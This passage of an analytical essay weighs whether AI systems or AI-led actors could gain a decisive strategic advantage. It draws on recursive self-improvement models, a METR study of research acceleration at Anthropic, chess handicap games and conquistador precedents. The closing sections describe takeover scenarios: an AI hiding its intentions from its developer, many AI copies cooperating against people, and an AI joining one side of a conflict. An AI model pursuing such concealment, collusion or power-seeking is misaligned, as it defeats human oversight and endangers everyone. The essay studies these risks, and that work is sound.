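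Forecasts made with human-built models can have the same weakness. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines 28 models that American forecasters used during the COVID-19 pandemic. The combined forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline, and the best single model had 33% less.

Shared mistakes do less harm when someone can check the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models deciding by majority vote were right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A firm that could recognise the right answer would therefore gain a lot from asking all of them, but a firm that could only count votes would do better to ask the best model alone. Shared errors also do no harm in a comparison if they affect every option equally. If copies overestimate the value of every factory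 site by $10 million, they still rank the sites correctly.

Adding human judgement to an AI forecast may improve it more than adding another copy of the same AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was slightly less accurate than market prices on one set of questions. Averaging the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, gave better forecasts than either alone. This favours the human-run firm with AI advisers, as long as its people form their own opinions before they read the advice.

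Copying can also turn a small mistake into a disaster. Suppose a chain has 10,000 shops, and each manager has a 1% chance per year of making a mistake that ruins the shop. With human managers who err independently, the chain loses about 100 shops a year and survives. If copies of one AI run every shop and all make the same mistake at once, the average loss is the same, but the chain has a 1% chance each year of losing all 10,000 shops. Over ten years, the chance of ruin is nearly 10%. The chain could reduce the risk by trying each change in a few shops first, but it would lose some of the copies' speed advantage.

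## Could such advantages become a decisive strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to prevail over all others combined. That is much harder to get than a win in a ten-year contest between two firms. An AI-run company could bankrupt every competitor in its industry and still be subject to the government's laws and taxes.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most to an AI seeking power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and earning money. He argues that an AI could turn one of these into the others. A system that is very good at AI research could make itself good at hacking, for example, and then use stolen computers to design weapons that nobody else has. The argument has four steps that need evidence:

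1. *AI research keeps paying off.* Each improvement has to make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder.
2. *The gains spread.* An AI that gets better at improving AI also has to get better at strategy, engineering and dealing with people.
3. *The lead lasts.* Rivals must fail to copy the leader's methods or find their own.
4. *Ability becomes power.* The leader has to turn its skill into enough money, machines or weapons to beat everyone else, even if they unite.

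Speed matters most for the third step. Bostrom thought that if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, one project would probably get there well before any other, whereas if it took years, several would have time to get there together. Even a lead of years may not be decisive. The United States didn't take over the world between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

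### The AI research feedback loop

AI companies already use AI to improve AI. To see when this progress would accelerate by itself, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed supply of chips. Let *A* be software efficiency, or how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research.

The result depends on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Good ideas get harder to find, which lowers *r*. In a simple version of the model, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(r−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

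| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 15 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times more efficient. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under four years, which is impossible, so something must stop the process before then. At r = 0.7, progress slows and the thousandfold improvement takes 15 years, but that would still be enormous.

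Nobody knows *r* precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1, because software efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. But it also cites estimates of software progress from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year at the largest scales. If research effort still triples each year, these imply an *r* from about 0.8 to 2.1, a range that includes both a process that fades and one that accelerates sharply.

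AI systems don't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much a better model adds to research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires a gain of at least 15% per point.

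Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after its models had gained about 16 points, and 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by just under 50%, well short of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

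The conclusion is sensitive to *r*, though. If *r* were 2.1, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough. Two of the paper's authors think nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration, according to a separate note on the paper (METR, 2026).

### Could computing power hold the research back?

AI researchers need chips both to run AI assistants and to test their ideas. If research requires a fixed mixture of thinking and experiments, more thinking soon stops helping. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can largely replace the other and below 1 when the two must be used together.

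Suppose thinking and experimental computing have equal weight in the standard formula, and thinking increases a hundredfold while computing stays the same. Effective research effort increases thirtyfold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, but doesn't quite double if it is 0.5. In the second case, even infinite thinking would only double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the biggest models also became much more expensive to train, so near-full-scale experiments cost more. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead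 of raw computing, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations yield these opposite answers, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of research, but a gap that large makes both elasticities hard to trust.

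In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect a rapid, sustained explosion of machine intelligence haven't given enough evidence for such a strong claim. He says that ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of the process can hold back the rest, and that physical limits eventually stop exponential growth. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it, since exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement at tasks such as chess.

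The first of these objections is already part of *r*, so it is a reason to measure *r*, not a separate reason to expect a low value. The point about slow parts restates the dispute over elasticity. Physical limits certainly exist but may be very far away. Thorstad's last objection fits the evidence best, because scores on the Epoch index rise by a fixed number of points each time computing power doubles. It isn't conclusive, however, since a steady gain in skill can still bring a large gain in research output, and more efficient software lets a company run more copies.

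Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that uses 50% of its chip's capacity. It can become at most twice as fast, however good AI gets at improving such programs. If AI quickly used up all such gains, research would accelerate for a while and then slow down, because further progress would depend on improvements AI couldn't make.

### What METR found at Anthropic

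The best evidence on the feedback loop comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff examined the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

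METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's speed had doubled, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely made important advances by itself. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person working faster doesn't mean the company speeds up by the same amount.

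The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. METR's independence makes the conclusion more credible than a company's own announcement. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, and outsiders can't judge who was right.

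The central number also has known weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, the acceleration could grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its staff weren't confident and had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times.

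The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a simple extrapolation that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR's findings alone don't support that conclusion. A company that doubles its speed once may have started an accelerating process or gained a large boost that won't repeat, and the two would look much the same after one year. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI can't yet design its own successor without human help, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

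METR's finding makes the first step of Bostrom's argument much more plausible than it was in 2025, but it is less informative about whether one company could stay ahead. Suppose a leader makes progress at twice the old rate and its rivals, who also use AI, at 1.4 times the old rate. The leader then gains 0.6 years of progress at the old rate each year, or 1.8 years' worth after three years. That is a serious commercial advantage, but three years leaves plenty of time for a leak, a defection or a government inspection.

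### How much can skill make up for?

Even an AI that stayed well ahead might start with far fewer resources than everyone else combined. Chess provides a clear measure of how much skill can make up for having fewer resources, because a strong program can start a game with some of its pieces missing.

In 2016 the program Komodo gave the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura small advantages, such as an extra pawn, and won their four-game match 2½–1½. But in 2020 it lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon when it started each game without a knight. Since then, the volunteers who develop another program, Leela Chess Zero, have trained versions specially for such games. These versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, and they can beat many club players after starting without a queen.

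The newer versions of Leela play better partly because they exploit human mistakes. An ordinary chess program chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so when it starts without a knight, it rates its position as nearly lost whatever it plays. Leela's specialised versions choose moves as if their opponent is weaker, and head for complicated positions where people tend to go wrong. An AI competing with humans could also gain from understanding the mistakes they make.

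However, people do better with more time to think, and a program left with only its king can't win. Most importantly, the human opponents play without assistance. A grandmaster who started a knight ahead and could consult an equally strong program would win almost every time. Barak and Edelman insist on this comparison with AI-assisted humans.

History is messier than chess but includes real contests for power. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) describes small groups that defeated much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports in the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors had better technology and experience,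 but not overwhelmingly better, so an AI might not need an overwhelming advantage either.

Historians attribute much of the Spanish success to other causes. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses epidemic disease and local allies, along with steel weapons. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war among the Incas.

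Albuquerque's case matters to Kokotajlo's argument because disease can't explain his victories. But he too had local help, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. The Portuguese mostly controlled ports and sea routes, and didn't conquer the large states inland.

Cortés's reliance on local allies weakens the analogy less than it may seem to. His 500 soldiers could not have beaten an empire by themselves, but a newcomer doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else if it can join an existing conflict and decide who wins. An AI with few resources might likewise offer its services to one side in a war or a political struggle. It would still need its allies to depend on it afterwards. Cortés had Spain's support, with more ships and settlers on the way, but an AI acting against its developer would have no such support.

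The defenders in Mexico also had little time to learn, and nobody there could breed warhorses or make steel in two years. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had longer, adopted horses and new tactics, and much of their territory stayed independent of Spain for more than two centuries. Modern rivals could adapt far faster if they could buy or copy an AI system nearly as good as the attacker's.

### Rivals, defenders and institutions

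One can argue against a decisive advantage while expecting AI to keep improving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep growing quickly and take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this slower change will set the pace of AI's effects on society.

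Kapoor and his colleagues plot the debate on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to keep AI within them. Kapoor and his colleagues place themselves among those who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and have founded a research organisation called STABL to work on that basis. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials would delay new drugs even if AI designed the drugs quickly, and ask how regulators could make the trials faster.

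This extends the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which distinguished the invention of AI methods from the development and adoption of useful products. They expected the whole process to take decades. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company that needs more computing to stay ahead can lose its lead if local opposition blocks its data centres.

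Institutions restrain actors that need their approval, such as drug companies, much more than actors that don't, such as hackers. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that one firm will soon dominate the economy, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of theft, sabotage or a military attack. For those dangers, Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. They consider it the most neglected form of defence.

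Their other main argument is that AI performs much better on tasks with easily verified results than on open-ended ones, a gap they call a "growing chasm". Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks with easily verified results. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

That result is compatible with METR's, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers much faster even if it can't produce a worthwhile paper alone. The disagreement is about what happens next. If humans still have to choose good research questions, they will limit how fast research can go. AI seems to be improving at this too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April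 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, individual decisions are easier to judge than a whole research programme.

The distinction also matters for the second step of Bostrom's argument. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at optimising software, mathematics and similar tasks but much more slowly at everything else. The leader would have extremely good software but only ordinary political judgement. It could still be very dangerous, because breaking into a computer network is a task where success is easy to verify. Success at governing a hostile population is harder to verify, and the leader couldn't practise it thousands of times first.

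Technology also spreads, as the quick simplifications of AI's mathematical proofs showed. Anthropic's redactions support this point, because the company evidently believes that its rivals could speed up if they knew its methods. A single departing employee could take the most important ones to a competitor.

### One AI, many AIs or one country

A single AI acting against its developer would have the hardest task. It would need all four steps to work while running on computers owned by people who could switch it off and use other AI systems to watch it. It could gain a decisive advantage if it improved extremely fast, or if it hid its intentions for a long time while people gave it increasing control. But if the feedback loop is as weak as Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate implies, competitors would have time to build systems of similar ability.

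Many AIs acting together could gain a decisive advantage without any one of them being far ahead of the others. Millions of copies might be working in companies, laboratories and armies before anyone noticed that they had goals of their own. Their combined share of the world's work could then matter more than any difference in skill, as Karnofsky argued. The crucial uncertainty in this case is whether the AIs would cooperate against people, and evidence about forecasting or chess does little to resolve it.

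A country that leads in AI starts with an army, tax revenue and perhaps chip factories, so it has much less to make up for. A modest lead could decide a conflict with a country of similar strength. Prevailing over all others combined would be far harder while some of them have nuclear weapons. Suppose an enemy could launch 100 warheads and the leader's defences stopped each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the rest. The chance of stopping them all would be

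0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If a defence had a 99.9% chance of intercepting each of 100 warheads, its chance of stopping them all would be about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. The leader would have to find a way to disable the weapons before launch, or achieve its goals without a war.

A small group inside the leading country might gain a decisive advantage more easily, because it would need to overcome only that country's own institutions. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture those institutions. Such a group would already have a legal claim to some of the country's soldiers and computers. AI that could do the work of officials and officers who refused to go along would be enough, even if it could not outwit the rest of the world.
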